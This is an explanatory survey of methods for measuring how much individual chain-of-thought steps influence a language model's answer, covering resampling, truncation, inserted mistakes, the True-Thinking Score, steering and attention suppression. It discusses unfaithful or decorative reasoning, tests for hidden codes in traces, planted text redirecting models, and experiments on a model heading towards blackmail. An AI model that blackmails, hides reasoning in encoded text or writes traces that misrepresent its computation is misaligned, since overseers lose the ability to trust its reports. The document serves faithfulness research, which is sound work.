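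One of their traces shows the same thing in a real problem, finding how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first headed towards an answer of 20. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits, so the correct answer is 19. The share of correct rollouts fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model decided to convert the number to decimal first. The model did the conversion later, got 419,430, worked out from this that the number has 19 binary digits, and eventually found its original mistake. Forcing an answer at sentence 13 misses the turning point because the model had not yet done the calculation.

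The effects of one sentence on another, mentioned earlier, come from the same rollouts. For a step i and a later sentence F, Bogdan and colleagues calculate

P(F appears | step i written) − P(F appears | something different written),

where a sentence counts as appearing if the rollout contains a close enough match. In the trace about page numbers, the sentence "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" raised the probability of a later decision to go through each step again by 0.32. A late recheck raised the probability of the trace's final answer sentence by 0.41. Doubts, then, can affect a trace through the checks they set off.

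All these results come from ten mathematics problems, which Bogdan and colleagues chose because the model's success on them varied. The choice is sensible, since a step cannot raise a success rate that is already 100%, but it means their averages do not describe traces in general.

### How many steps change the odds

Du and colleagues cover more problems, including easy ones. They took 30 problems from each of six mathematics benchmarks and had three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, answer each problem ten times. For these runs they turned off thinking mode, in which the models write a long trace before responding. They also ran the smallest model in thinking mode on three of the benchmarks. They split the text into steps at blank lines, so a step is often longer than a sentence, and sampled 50 rollouts at each step.

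Du and colleagues call a step consequential if its advantage is above 0.1 or below −0.1. Deciding this from two neighbouring sets of 50 rollouts would be unreliable, so they apply changepoint detection to the whole series of estimated values along the trace. The algorithm divides the series into stretches with a constant value, choosing the division that best fits the rollouts after a penalty for each extra stretch. They set the penalty so that the algorithm detects a changepoint in at most 2% of simulated flat series.

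Each changepoint then has to pass two more tests. The probability that the true jump is larger than 0.1 must be at least 95%, and the data must locate the jump at one particular step. The algorithm found 17,310 changepoints for self-advantage. Of these, 10,061 passed the first test, and 7,563 passed both. The median jump among those 7,563 was about 0.31.

For the smallest model, about 2% of steps were consequential without thinking mode and about 0.5% with it, though thinking-mode traces contain hundreds of steps. Almost all responses to the hardest problems, from the AIME competition, had at least one consequential step. A smaller share of responses did on the easier benchmarks GSM8K and MATH500, presumably because the model was likely to reach its answer from the start.

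Two seemingly similar steps in the same trace, on a competition geometry problem, had different effects on the final answer. In the first, the model suspected an error in the problem setup and decided to check again. This did not change the probability of reaching its final answer. In the second, 85 steps later, it wrote "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A". That step uncovered a sign error, and the probability rose from about 52% to about 94%. Du and colleagues then test whether a reader could have told the two steps apart.

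The 2% figure leaves out steps that affect the answer without causing a sharp jump. A trace can climb from 20% to 90% in many small increments without a single step counting as consequential. The method can also misattribute gradual climbs. In simulations where the value rose evenly over five steps, it wrongly gave one step the credit in 81% of cases. In the real data, the model reached 59% of its wrong answers in thinking mode by a gradual climb towards that answer and 24% by a sudden one.

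Du and colleagues' results by type of step only partly agree with those of Bogdan and colleagues. In correct responses without thinking mode, expressions of uncertainty and self-checks were most often consequential. In thinking mode, calculations and expressions of uncertainty were. In incorrect responses, the step stating the final answer was most often consequential, and Du and colleagues take this to suggest that the model without thinking mode often makes up a wrong answer at the very end. Bogdan and colleagues found such steps to be the least important type, but their traces came from a reasoning model, and they excluded sentences after the answer had settled. Both studies rank doubt and backtracking highly, but the low rank Bogdan and colleagues give calculations is less certain.

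Du and colleagues conclude that some models do better because they have effectively solved more of the problems before the response begins. The share of responses in which a correct answer was likely from the first step to the last rose from 24% to 61% with thinking mode on, and from 25% to 39% with larger models. These figures don't quite show that the problems were already solved, because value is the success rate of complete rollouts, including their reasoning. A high value at the first step means that the model will reliably reason its way to the answer, but it may still need that reasoning. Forcing answers at the first step would show whether the model could already answer without it.

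### Sampling error

Each of these scores is estimated from a limited number of rollouts, so it can have a large error. With 50 rollouts on each side of a step and a success rate near one half, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of 10 percentage points. Du and colleagues calculate that a direct comparison of this size can reliably detect only advantages of about 0.28 or more. Detecting an advantage of 0.1 would take about 392 rollouts at each step.

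Testing more steps produces more false positives. In a trace of 300 steps with no effect, a test with a 5% false positive rate will flag about 15 of them. To see how much of this noise ends up in real results, Du and colleagues split their rollouts in half, selected steps using one half and retested them on the other. Only 10 to 36% of the steps flagged by direct comparison passed again, compared with 97 to 99% of those flagged by changepoint detection. Changepoint detection is more reliable because it pools rollouts across neighboring steps, so a stretch of 25 steps with a constant value provides 1,250 rollouts, compared with 50 for a single step.

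Changepoint detection still misses smaller effects. In simulations it found a jump of 0.3 in 96% of cases, but a jump of 0.15 only about half the time. So the true share of steps with an advantage beyond 0.1 is probably somewhat higher than 2%.

Noise also biases KL scores upward, because two samples from the same distribution usually differ a little, and any difference makes the score positive. With two equally likely answers and 100 rollouts on each side, a step that has no effect scores about 0.01 nats on average. If the filter leaves only 10 alternatives on one side, the average rises to about 0.06 nats. The experimenter can at least avoid infinite scores by adding a small number to every answer's count.

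The filter makes estimates unstable when a step is highly predictable. Suppose 95 of the 100 alternatives to the plan had been similar to it, leaving five that differed. The counterfactual importance would be 1.90 if none of the five reached 60, 1.05 (as before) if one did, and 0.53 if two did. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the estimates can vary a lot when fewer than about ten alternatives remain, and Du and colleagues give this as a reason for preferring advantage. The problem affects calculations more than plans, because fewer of their alternatives differ. However, small samples bias KL scores upward, so this bias probably does not explain why calculations scored lower.

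### What it costs

Reliable estimates take a lot of compute. *Thought Anchors* used 100 rollouts for each sentence in 20 traces of about 144 sentences, or almost 290,000 rollouts in total. Du and colleagues left out thinking-mode responses with more than 600 steps, which would each have needed over 30,000 rollouts, and kept 81% of the responses. Macar and colleagues name the compute required as the main limitation of resampling, and consider the method better suited to studying finished traces than to monitoring them as the model writes.

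One way to save is to pool similar sentences from many traces. When Macar and colleagues studied how Qwen3-8B decides whether to interview a job applicant, they generated 500 traces for each version of a CV and resampled only once from each sentence. They then grouped the sentences into 32 clusters by meaning and calculated the average change in the probability of a "yes" when the model wrote a sentence from that cluster:

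Effect(C) = average over sentences i in C of [ p(yes | trace up to i) − p(yes | trace up to i − 1) ].

This measure averages advantage over a cluster, and it is not a reliable estimate for any single sentence in a single trace. It is still better than counting which sentences accompany which decisions. When the model wrote "Therefore, the answer is no", it decided against the applicant 99% of the time, but the sentence had almost no effect because the earlier text had already determined the decision.

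Another way is to pool neighbouring positions in the same trace. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) sampled 1.77 billion tokens to analyse 100 multiple-choice questions with two 8-billion-parameter models, or almost nine million tokens per question and model. They found that the fluctuations between positions were mostly sampling noise, which shrank in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rollouts, so halving the error takes four times as many rollouts. With enough rollouts, the answer distribution became smooth except for sudden changes at a few forking points.

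Bigelow and colleagues use this regularity to reduce the number of samples needed. Their method uses changepoint detection to find likely forking points, then averages the answers from neighbouring positions between those points, giving closer positions more weight. When they sampled at every fourth token, 5 rollouts per position with smoothing were as accurate as about 25 without it, and 30 were as accurate as about 100.

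However, the savings are smallest near forking points, which matter most. There, the error more than doubled with samples every 16 tokens instead of every 4, and at wider spacings the method effectively missed the fork. Smoothing helped near moderate forks but not near larger ones, and at the largest it was slightly worse than the raw data. The method's 90% intervals were also too narrow, covering the observed data only 48 to 64% of the time on the questions used to develop the method, so Bigelow and colleagues advise using the estimates without the intervals.

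## Measuring importance by altering or deleting a step

In resampling, the model writes the new text. An experimenter can instead edit the trace directly, for example by deleting a sentence or altering a number, and check whether the answer changes. This takes far fewer rollouts, and sometimes none. It also allows tests with text that the model would hardly ever write at that point, such as a wrong sum in an easy problem. But the model may treat such text differently from its own.

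### The four tests of 2023

Lanham, Chen and colleagues introduced four such tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), and many later methods are variants of these. Each test targets one way a trace could be unfaithful, and the researchers treat none as conclusive. They studied a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, where its traces averaged only four sentences.

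Truncation, or early answering, tests for post-hoc reasoning, which the model writes after its answer is already settled. The test cuts each trace after every sentence, has the model answer immediately, and counts how often that answer matches the one it gives after the full trace. The summary score is roughly the average share of early answers that differ from the final one. A score of 0 means the model gave its final answer from the start.

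Inserting mistakes is another way to test whether a model ignores its trace. A second model rewrites one sentence to contain an error, and the original model continues the trace from there. If the answer changes, the model was probably not ignoring its trace. In one example, 30% of a population own a television, 24% of those own at least four, and the correct answer is 7.2%. The inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues write that the model often picks the closest option when its result is not listed, but here the closest was 7.2%. Had the model picked that, the test would have recorded no change even though the model had followed the mistake.

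The table gives results for five of the eight sets. The first two columns of numbers show the average share of answers that changed.

| Questions | Truncation | Inserted mistakes | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
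| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

A chain of thought can change many answers without improving accuracy much. On LogiQA, it raised accuracy by only about one point, yet of the other datasets tested, only AQuA had answers that depended on it more. On HellaSwag, it lowered accuracy.

Lanham and colleagues used the other two tests to study where the benefit of a trace comes from. To check whether the extra tokens help simply by giving the network more room to compute, whatever they say, they replaced the trace with strings of dots of various lengths. Accuracy did not rise at any length, and on some question sets it fell slightly. To check whether the wording carries a hidden code that helps the model but means nothing to a reader, they had a model paraphrase the beginning of each trace without seeing the question,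 and then let the original model continue. Accuracy stayed about the same on almost every set.

Lanham and colleagues also compared how often models of different sizes gave a different answer with the full trace than with no trace. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion. On addition problems, the trace changed the answer less often when the problem was easier or the model larger. They conclude that larger models reason less faithfully on most of these tasks. However, they measured how much the answer depended on the trace, and they acknowledge that they had no independent way to see how the model reached its answers and that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful.

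### What became of these tests

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), a companion paper from the same month, explains the logic of truncating the reasoning or inserting mistakes into it. If the model then gives a different answer, it is not ignoring the reasoning. The paper found that when models had reasoned by breaking the question into smaller ones, they changed their answers much more often after the reasoning was corrupted.

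Later versions of truncation use probabilities instead of counting changed answers. *LIFT* (2025), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, scores step i by

s_i = ln p(a | question, full trace) − ln p(a | question, steps before i),

where a is the model's answer. This gives the combined importance of step i and everything after it. In the counting problem from the previous section, 20% of forced answers were correct just before the plan, 25% just after it, and 30% just before the sum. If 95% are correct after the full trace, the plan scores ln(0.95 / 0.20) = 1.56 and the sum scores ln(0.95 / 0.30) = 1.15. The plan scores higher only because its score includes the sum. Subtracting the next step's score leaves the plan's own part, ln(0.25 / 0.20) = 0.22, which is the forced-answer approach again. The advantage of truncation, as *LIFT* points out, is that the model never has to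 read an unnatural or inconsistent step.

Lanham and colleagues used the filler test to see whether extra tokens, in the form of dots, improve accuracy. Zaman and Srivastava use it as another test of whether the answer depends on the trace. They replace the whole trace with a single "..." and count the trace as faithful if the answer changes. They use only one set of dots because repeated filler gives less reliable measurements.

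Inserted mistakes have become more varied. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) corrupts traces with arithmetic errors, wrong unit conversions, sycophancy, skipped steps and unnecessary steps. Most recent studies of single steps also build on the inserted-mistake test, and differ mainly in how they treat the rest of the trace.

### The text after the altered step

An experimenter who alters a step has to decide what to do with the text that follows it. Leaving that text in place is simplest, but it can hide the effect. If we change "50 + 20 − 10 = 60" to "50 + 20 − 10 = 70" and leave "So the answer is 60" at the end, the model may well read the answer off the last sentence. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) raises this objection to studies that corrupt finished traces. It hypothesizes that a model reading a completed trace mostly follows any explicit statement of the answer, so corruption will matter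 where the trace states the answer, not where it calculates it. This could hold even if the model used the calculation while writing the trace.

Effects tend to be small when the rest of the trace stays intact. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) replaced a step with text of the same length from another problem. Replacing steps that a detector had flagged lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Replacing a neighbouring or random step lowered it by about 2 points. The difference is statistically significant, but both drops are small.

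*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) lists its edits to single steps among its negative results. It attributes this to redundancy, because the model can recover the answer from the other steps when one important step is missing. Its main experiments therefore keep a chosen set of steps and remove the rest.

The experimenter can instead remove everything after the altered step. The model is then either asked for an answer immediately, as in the True-Thinking Score, or allowed to continue reasoning, as in the continuation test.

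### The True-Thinking Score

Zhao and colleagues try to measure how much each sentence contributes to the answer, including sentences that repeat what the trace has already established. They cut the trace after a sentence, add the words "The final result is", and measure the probability that the model gives the same answer as after its full trace. Then they alter the sentence and measure this probability again. They alter it by adding a random nonzero whole number between −3 and 3 to the numbers in it, which leaves its length, wording and logic almost unchanged. If a sentence has no numbers, they delete it.

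They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in all the earlier steps altered too. This gives two effects:

necessity effect = P(answer | earlier steps intact, step intact) − P(answer | earlier steps intact, step altered)

sufficiency effect = P(answer | earlier steps altered, step intact) − P(answer | earlier steps altered, step altered)

The True-Thinking Score is the average of their absolute values:

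TTS = ½ × ( |necessity effect| + |sufficiency effect| ).

Suppose that in the counting problem the model has written "50 + 20 − 10 = 60" and then adds a check: "40 numbers are in neither group, and 100 − 40 = 60." These are invented probabilities that the model answers 60:

| | Check intact | Check altered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier steps intact | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Earlier steps altered | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

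The score is (0.02 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.21. The check matters little when the sum is intact, because the model can get 60 from the sum, so the necessity effect alone would make the check look almost useless. Keeping the check intact makes a large difference when the sum has been changed to "51 + 22 − 9 = 58". The term "sufficiency" is rather generous, because the effect shows only that the step helps when the others don't. Even with the check intact, the model gives 60 only 55% of the time.

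Taking absolute values means a harmful step can score as highly as a helpful one. Zhao and colleagues chose this because they wanted to measure how much the model uses a step, whether or not the step is right.

Because the model has to answer at once, the score has the same main weakness as forced answers. Plans will probably score low, however much they shape the rest of the trace. Zhao and colleagues find that later steps score higher on average, as one would expect when answers are forced.

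### How many steps are decorative

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score, the average of the two effects, is at most 0.005, or half a percentage point. This threshold is strict enough that a step with a necessity effect of 0.02 and no sufficiency effect would not count as decorative, because it would score 0.01.

Many steps still fall below the threshold. On the MATH benchmark, nearly 60% of the steps by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Larger models generally had fewer decorative steps, but Kimi-K2.6, with about a trillion parameters, had more than the much smaller Nemotron. Few steps have a large effect. For a 7-billion-parameter model on AIME problems, the average score was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3.

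Most decorative steps were calculations, but this doesn't show that calculations are more likely to be decorative than other steps. Most sentences in a mathematical trace contain digits or operators, and the sorting rules count nearly any such step as a calculation unless it fits a more specific type.

A model's checks of its own work can also have little effect on its answer. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, Nemotron3-Nano simplified a trigonometric expression to cot x and then verified the result. Altering the numbers in the verification made it nonsensical but changed the probability of cot x by less than one part in a hundred billion. Zhao and colleagues take such cases as a reason to distrust traces as a record of computation, although a low score can also have other explanations, such as the model having a second way to reach the same answer.

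### Pruning the low-scoring steps

If decorative steps do nothing, removing them should not reduce accuracy. Zhao and colleagues ranked the steps in traces by Nemotron3-Super-120B by score, removed some of them, and had the model answer from the rest. The model kept most of its accuracy on MATH when they removed the lowest-scoring half, and accuracy fell a little when they removed the lowest-scoring 70%. Removing high-scoring steps reduced accuracy quickly.

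Deleting several steps together gives better evidence than deleting one at a time, because the deleted steps can no longer stand in for one another. But the deleted steps were in context when the model wrote the original trace, and they may have helped it write the steps that remain. The ranking also uses the model's final answer and tends to favour late steps. If the remaining half includes a sentence that states the answer, the model may only need to read it there, as *The Last Word Often Wins* suggests.

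A stronger test is whether a model can learn to write the shorter traces itself. Zhao and colleagues trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 of its own MATH traces with half the steps removed, and compared this method with two other ways of training for brevity.

| Training | MATH accuracy | MATH tokens | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 732 | 76% | 349 |
| TokenSkip | 84% | 686 | 76% | 308 |
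| Self-training on concise traces | 79% | 496 | 79% | 324 |
| Self-training on traces pruned by TTS | 88% | 488 | 87% | 279 |

The paper reports that this training cut the length of the reasoning by 66%, but its table shows a drop from 732 to 488 tokens on MATH, which is a cut of 33%. The 66% may be the share that remained, since the new traces are about 67% as long as the old ones. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the cut was 20%. Keeping the same accuracy on MATH with a third fewer tokens is still a good result. The gain on GSM8K is harder to interpret, because the model started out worse on these school problems than on MATH's competition problems, which is odd.

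Pruning results support the claim that traces can be shorter, but they provide little evidence about whether traces become more faithful. In the dependence sense of faithfulness, the average surviving step has more influence, but only because the experimenter selected steps for influence. Deleting sentences can't reveal a cause that the trace left out, such as a friend's remark that drove the answer. Pruning may even remove an honest admission, if writing the admission had no effect of its own. It can remove false statements, such as a description of a check that never happened, but it removes true reports of redundant work just as readily.

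The retrained model writes new traces, and accuracy and length don't show whether these describe its computation any better. Zhao and colleagues suggest using the score as a reward in reinforcement learning, to make traces more efficient and more trustworthy. Such a reward would favour steps that the answer depends on, but it would also discourage a model from checking its work in a second way, even if the check were genuine and useful to a reader.

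### Steering a model towards or away from a step

The score depends only on the model's outputs, so it doesn't show whether high-scoring and low-scoring steps also differ inside the network. Zhao and colleagues averaged the hidden states at the last token of steps scoring at least 0.9 and subtracted the same average for steps scoring 0. The difference is a direction in the space of hidden states. Adding this direction to a step's hidden states should make the model use the step more, and subtracting it should make the model use the step less.

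They tried this on altered steps. In the engagement test, the model gives the correct answer despite an altered step, and the experimenters add the direction to see whether the answer becomes wrong. In the disengagement test, an altered step has misled the model, and they subtract the direction to see whether the correct answer returns. These are the shares of answers that flipped at the best layer, on problems from the AMC competition:

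| Model | Engagement: the direction | Engagement: a random one | Disengagement: the direction | Disengagement: a random one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 55.0% | 4.0% | 55.7% | 26.9% |
| Llama-3.1 | 17.6% | 3.5% | 35.3% | 20.6% |
| Nemotron | 35.7% | 4.5% | 54.5% | 45.5% |

The engagement results are more convincing than the disengagement results. Random directions rarely made the model answer incorrectly, so the effect is not just damage to the hidden states, although the test counts any wrong answer, not only the one the altered numbers imply. Random directions had more effect in the disengagement test, where they flipped roughly half as many answers as the chosen direction for Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1, and over four fifths as many for Nemotron. Disturbing a misleading step in almost any way may therefore sometimes make the model rely on the earlier, correct steps instead.

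The direction also transferred to other benchmarks, and adding it raised attention to the steered tokens by 193% on average. Another experiment used cases where the model wrote a correct check but still followed altered earlier steps to a wrong answer. Adding the direction to the check recovered the correct answer in up to about 51% of these cases.

These experiments support including the sufficiency effect in the score. On MATH, a direction based on the necessity effect alone flipped 10.0% and 41.6% of answers in the two tests, compared with 38.0% and 62.5% for a direction based on the full score. The experiments also suggest that 0.005 is not a natural boundary. When Zhao and colleagues built directions from steps scoring below 0.03 instead of high-scoring steps, steering had a negligible effect, so the model may treat those steps much like steps scoring zero.

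### Letting the model continue after an error

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, remove everything after the altered step and let the model continue. Their procedure resembles the 2023 method of inserting mistakes, but they take the answer directly from the continuation. Asking for it in a separate turn would let the model work it out again from the question. They also sort the continuations by how the model responds to the error.

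Suppose we change the first step of the ticket trace to "A child's ticket costs 20 ÷ 5 = 7 pounds." The model can ignore the error and write that an adult's ticket costs 8 pounds. It can correct the error by writing "Wait, 20 ÷ 5 is 4." Or it can follow the error, doubling 7 to get 14 and answering 21.

Jia and Mu applied the test to Gemma-2-9B on problems it had answered correctly in at least three steps. They altered a step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the trace. On GSM8K, they changed a number or an operator. On MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, they made verbal changes, such as confidently asserting a wrong answer, ruling out the right one or reversing a conclusion. An AI judge helped label the 21,238 continuations.

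| Benchmark | Followed | Corrected | Ignored | Accuracy before edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.9% | 1.6% | 94.5% | 86.5% |
| MMLU | 22.3% | 36.3% | 41.5% | 74.8% |
| BBH | 40.9% | 21.7% | 37.4% | 57.9% |

The model followed the error more often on harder benchmarks. Jia and Mu interpret this as a shift from decorative to "load-bearing" reasoning. In their view, the model relies on the trace for hard problems but can solve easy ones whatever the trace says. Lanham and colleagues had found the same tendency with easy and hard sums. Jia and Mu limit their claim to whether the text affects the answer, and accept that a trace may still describe the model's computation correctly even if the model doesn't need it.

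### Difficulty or the type of edit

The comparison between benchmarks is flawed because the easiest one received different edits from the other two. Jia and Mu therefore added verbal edits on GSM8K and numerical edits on harder problems. The clearest comparison uses multistep arithmetic from BBH. The table shows how often the model followed the error.

| | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
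| Numerical edit | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Verbal edit | 6.5% | 18.6% |

With either type of edit, the model followed the error more often on the harder problems. The size of the numerical error made little difference. Adding 1 to a number misled the model on arithmetic 68.1% of the time, and doubling it did so 66.4% of the time.

Jia and Mu then fitted a regression to 28,584 continuations, and attributed 98.8% of the variation it explains to difficulty and only 0.8% to the type of edit. These figures overstate how well they separated the two effects. On multistep arithmetic, the type of edit made a difference of 45.9 points, while difficulty made a difference of only 12.1 points among verbal edits. The regression treats multistep arithmetic as the highest of four levels of difficulty, but the data at that level include only numerical edits, so it attributes much of their large effect to difficulty.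 On logical expressions and object counting, the model followed numerical edits only 18.9% and 16.2% of the time, slightly less often than verbal edits. An error seems to spread most when it is in the calculation that the problem requires.

Jia and Mu consider the differences between MMLU subjects their cleanest evidence, because every subject has four options and the same kinds of edit. The model followed 7.5% of errors in high-school psychology, where its accuracy was 93%, and 52.2% in college mathematics, where it was 36%. An alternative explanation is that a model with 36% accuracy on four-option questions gets many answers right by luck, and almost any disturbance might change a lucky answer. Harmlessly rewording a step at the same point would show how many answers change even without an error.

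The position of the edit also matters. The model followed 33.5% of early errors but only 22.5% of late ones, partly because an early error has more steps in which to spread. True-Thinking Scores, by contrast, are higher for later steps. Forced answers and full rollouts gave similarly conflicting results for plans and calculations, so whether early or late steps look more important depends partly on whether the model is allowed to continue reasoning.

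### How reliable the labels are

Ignoring an error and correcting it both lead to the right answer, so a judge has to tell them apart from the text. Jia and Mu had the continuations that did not follow the error judged again with four versions of the instructions. The share labelled "ignored" ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% and depended largely on how the judge treated a model that silently used the correct number. The original instructions count this as a correction.

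Two people also labelled 500 continuations. They agreed with each other on 97.4% of them, and always on whether the model had followed the error. Their labels matched the published ones 96.2% of the time on whether the model had followed the error, but only 76.0% of the time when they also had to distinguish ignoring the error from correcting it. Most of the mismatches were continuations with a published label of correction that both people labelled as ignoring the error. The 36.3% correction rate on MMLU is therefore probably too high.

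A model that writes "Wait, that's wrong" has clearly read the altered step, whereas one that continues as before may not have used it at all. This distinction gives the most evidence about whether the model used the step, but its labels are the least reliable.

Even the figure for BBH is uncertain. In a small random sample, people judged that the model had followed the error in 24% of the BBH cases, compared with 44% according to the published labels. The automatic scoring had sometimes marked correct answers as wrong. The order of the benchmarks stayed the same, with 15% for MMLU and 0% for GSM8K.

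### Other models

Llama-3.1-8B, which was less accurate than Gemma on all three benchmarks, followed 12.4% of errors on GSM8K, 62.8% on MMLU and 65.5% on BBH. Jia and Mu also tried verbal edits on GSM8K with this model, but 97.7% of the continuations were empty because Llama treated the inserted statement of an answer as the end of the solution. This fits the idea that explicit answer text has an especially strong influence.

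The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B followed far fewer errors (5.1%, 2.7% and 16.8%). Jia and Mu suggest that its training taught it to check its work. But they altered steps in the solution that the model writes after its long thinking section. By then it has already worked through the problem, which may be why it could resist the errors. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the model would respond to an error within its thinking.

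Jia and Mu also tried to steer Gemma with a direction that predicts whether it will follow an error. Adding this direction changed almost nothing over 11,556 generations, and a combination of eight directions flipped only 24.6% of the cases in which the model had followed the error. This contrasts with the engagement results of Zhao and colleagues, who steered the tokens of the altered step itself, forced an immediate answer and reported the best layer. Jia and Mu instead steered the model as it generated the continuation. It may be easier to change how a model processes a step than to change how it continues afterwards.

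### Text the model would not have written

Macar and colleagues object to artificial edits in general. They call replacement text on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it at that point, and off-policy otherwise. Handwritten sentences and sentences from a different context are both off-policy. They worry that a model may ignore or quickly override a sentence that doesn't fit, so the experiment underestimates what such a sentence can do.

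To test this, the experimenters inserted sentences into traces in which a model was heading towards blackmail or whistleblowing. The sentences did things such as express doubt, raise ethical concerns or suggest an alternative. Some were handwritten, some came from other models, and some came from the same model in another context. For the on-policy version, the experimenters sampled many possible next sentences and picked ones with the intended meaning.

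Off-policy sentences usually had little effect on the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing, while on-policy sentences had much larger effects, in some cases reducing the rate to zero. Macar and colleagues also examined the text immediately around each insertion to see whether the model changed its plan, merely acknowledged the sentence, or continued as before.

| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: plan changed | Acknowledged | No effect | Whistleblowing: plan changed | Acknowledged | No effect |
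|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From another model | 64.2% | 9.7% | 26.1% | 70.5% | 3.8% | 25.7% |
| Handwritten | 64.7% | 10.7% | 24.5% | 78.5% | 7.5% | 14.0% |
| Same model, other context | 62.0% | 10.3% | 27.6% | 77.8% | 4.5% | 17.8% |
| On-policy | 67.4% | 21.1% | 11.4% | 87.4% | 5.5% | 7.1% |

The model ignored on-policy sentences at most about half as often as the others. In the blackmail scenario, though, it changed its plan almost equally often in all four cases, so the local differences are much smaller than the differences in the final outcome. This may be because the model returns to its old plan more easily after an off-policy sentence.

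It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from plausibility itself. A typical handwritten sentence was "Actually, I'm not sure about this", while an on-policy one was "However, that's speculative", right after the model had speculated about who might have a passcode. The on-policy sentence might have more effect because it targets a particular weak point in the reasoning. When Macar and colleagues had an AI agent write sentences using the model's token probabilities, these still had less effect than on-policy ones, so a high probability alone isn't enough to match the on-policy effect.

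The local pattern was reversed on MATH problems. Handwritten sentences had no local effect in 9.2% of cases, compared with 32.3% for on-policy sentences, and they changed the plan more often. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context. Because the True-Thinking Score and much of the continuation test rely on mathematical problems, the objection applies less strongly to them than to similar edits to a model's deliberations about what to do.

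Jia and Mu concede that no model would spontaneously write some of their inserted sentences, but they reply that deployed models increasingly receive text they did not write. A search tool may return a false statement, a second model may supply faulty reasoning, or an attacker may plant a sentence in a document. Finding out whether such text changes the output requires testing it, even if the model would be unlikely to write it. Jia and Mu also found that, on all three benchmarks, continuations that followed an inserted error repeated more of the inserted words and numbers than continuations that ignored it, which shows that the strange text did not simply disrupt the model.

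The on-policy comparison measures what a sentence contributed to the trace in which the model wrote it, while measuring how easily outside text can redirect a model requires an off-policy edit. The continuation test only approximates the effect of outside text, because it presents the error as the model's own previous sentence. A tool's output is usually labeled as such, and a model might rely on it more or less than on its own words.

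## Measuring importance by blocking attention to a step

Bogdan and colleagues use a third method, which they call attention suppression. They stop every token after a chosen sentence from attending to that sentence, then measure how much the model's predictions change in each later sentence. Unlike resampling and editing, this method leaves the text of the trace unchanged. They use it mainly to map how the steps of a trace depend on one another.

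### How the block works

The experimenter runs the model twice over a finished trace, using teacher forcing. At each position, the model computes probabilities for the next token, and the experimenter then supplies the token from the original trace instead of sampling one.

The first run is normal. In the second, a mask hides the chosen step from all later tokens, in every layer and every attention head. Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2025), in *KisMATH*, write the operation as a sum that leaves out the hidden tokens. In simplified notation, a head's output for token i is

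output_i = Σ w_ik × v_k, summed over accessible tokens k that are not in the hidden step,

where w_ik is the attention weight and v_k is the value vector. If the mask sets the hidden tokens' scores to minus infinity, the other weights grow so that they still sum to one. Suppose a head puts 0.6 of its weight on the hidden step, 0.3 on a second step and 0.1 on a third. With the block, the last two weights become 0.75 and 0.25.

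For each later token, the experimenter calculates the KL divergence between the model's probabilities with normal attention and with attention blocked, then averages the divergences over each later sentence. Bogdan and colleagues average the logarithms of the divergences, which stops one token from dominating the result. If a sentence has three tokens with divergences of 0.001, 0.01 and 2, the plain average is 0.67, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 0.027.

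Blocking attention to each sentence in turn produces a table of how much each sentence affects every later one. For a trace of 144 sentences, this takes 144 extra runs over existing text, while resampling 100 times per sentence requires generating 14,400 new rollouts.

### What the block isolates

In the ticket trace, suppose we block attention to step 1, which says that a child's ticket costs 4 pounds. Step 2 reads "An adult's ticket costs 2 × 4 = 8 pounds." When the model predicts the "4", it can't access the price in step 1, so its probability for "4" may fall, unless it repeats the division using the numbers in the prompt. After that, the 4 is in the text of step 2, so the model hardly needs step 1 to predict the 8. By step 3, both prices are available from step 2.

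The block may therefore affect only a token or two, even though changing the price in step 1 would change the total. It doesn't remove information that later steps have already copied from the hidden step, so suppression mainly measures direct effects along a fixed trace. Bogdan and colleagues want to measure direct effects because they expect them to show the logical connections between sentences more precisely.

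The separation is not exact, because suppression fixes the words of the later steps but not their hidden states. The tokens of step 2 can't attend to step 1 either, so their hidden states may change, and step 3 then uses the changed states. We could instead stop only the tokens of step 3 from attending to step 1. That would fit Pearl's definition better, but step 3 could still get information about step 1 from the hidden states of step 2, even information that step 2 never states.

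Bogdan and colleagues name two assumptions behind the method. The first is that the model's token probabilities capture what a sentence means. But a shift from "so" to "therefore" adds to the divergence without changing the meaning, and a change to one crucial digit may have little effect on the average over a long sentence.

The second assumption is that the model still behaves normally when it can't access part of its text. Bogdan and colleagues present this as an assumption, although Saha and colleagues cite them as asserting it. In their limitations section, Bogdan and colleagues even say that the method effectively makes the model process out-of-distribution information, meaning input unlike anything in its training.

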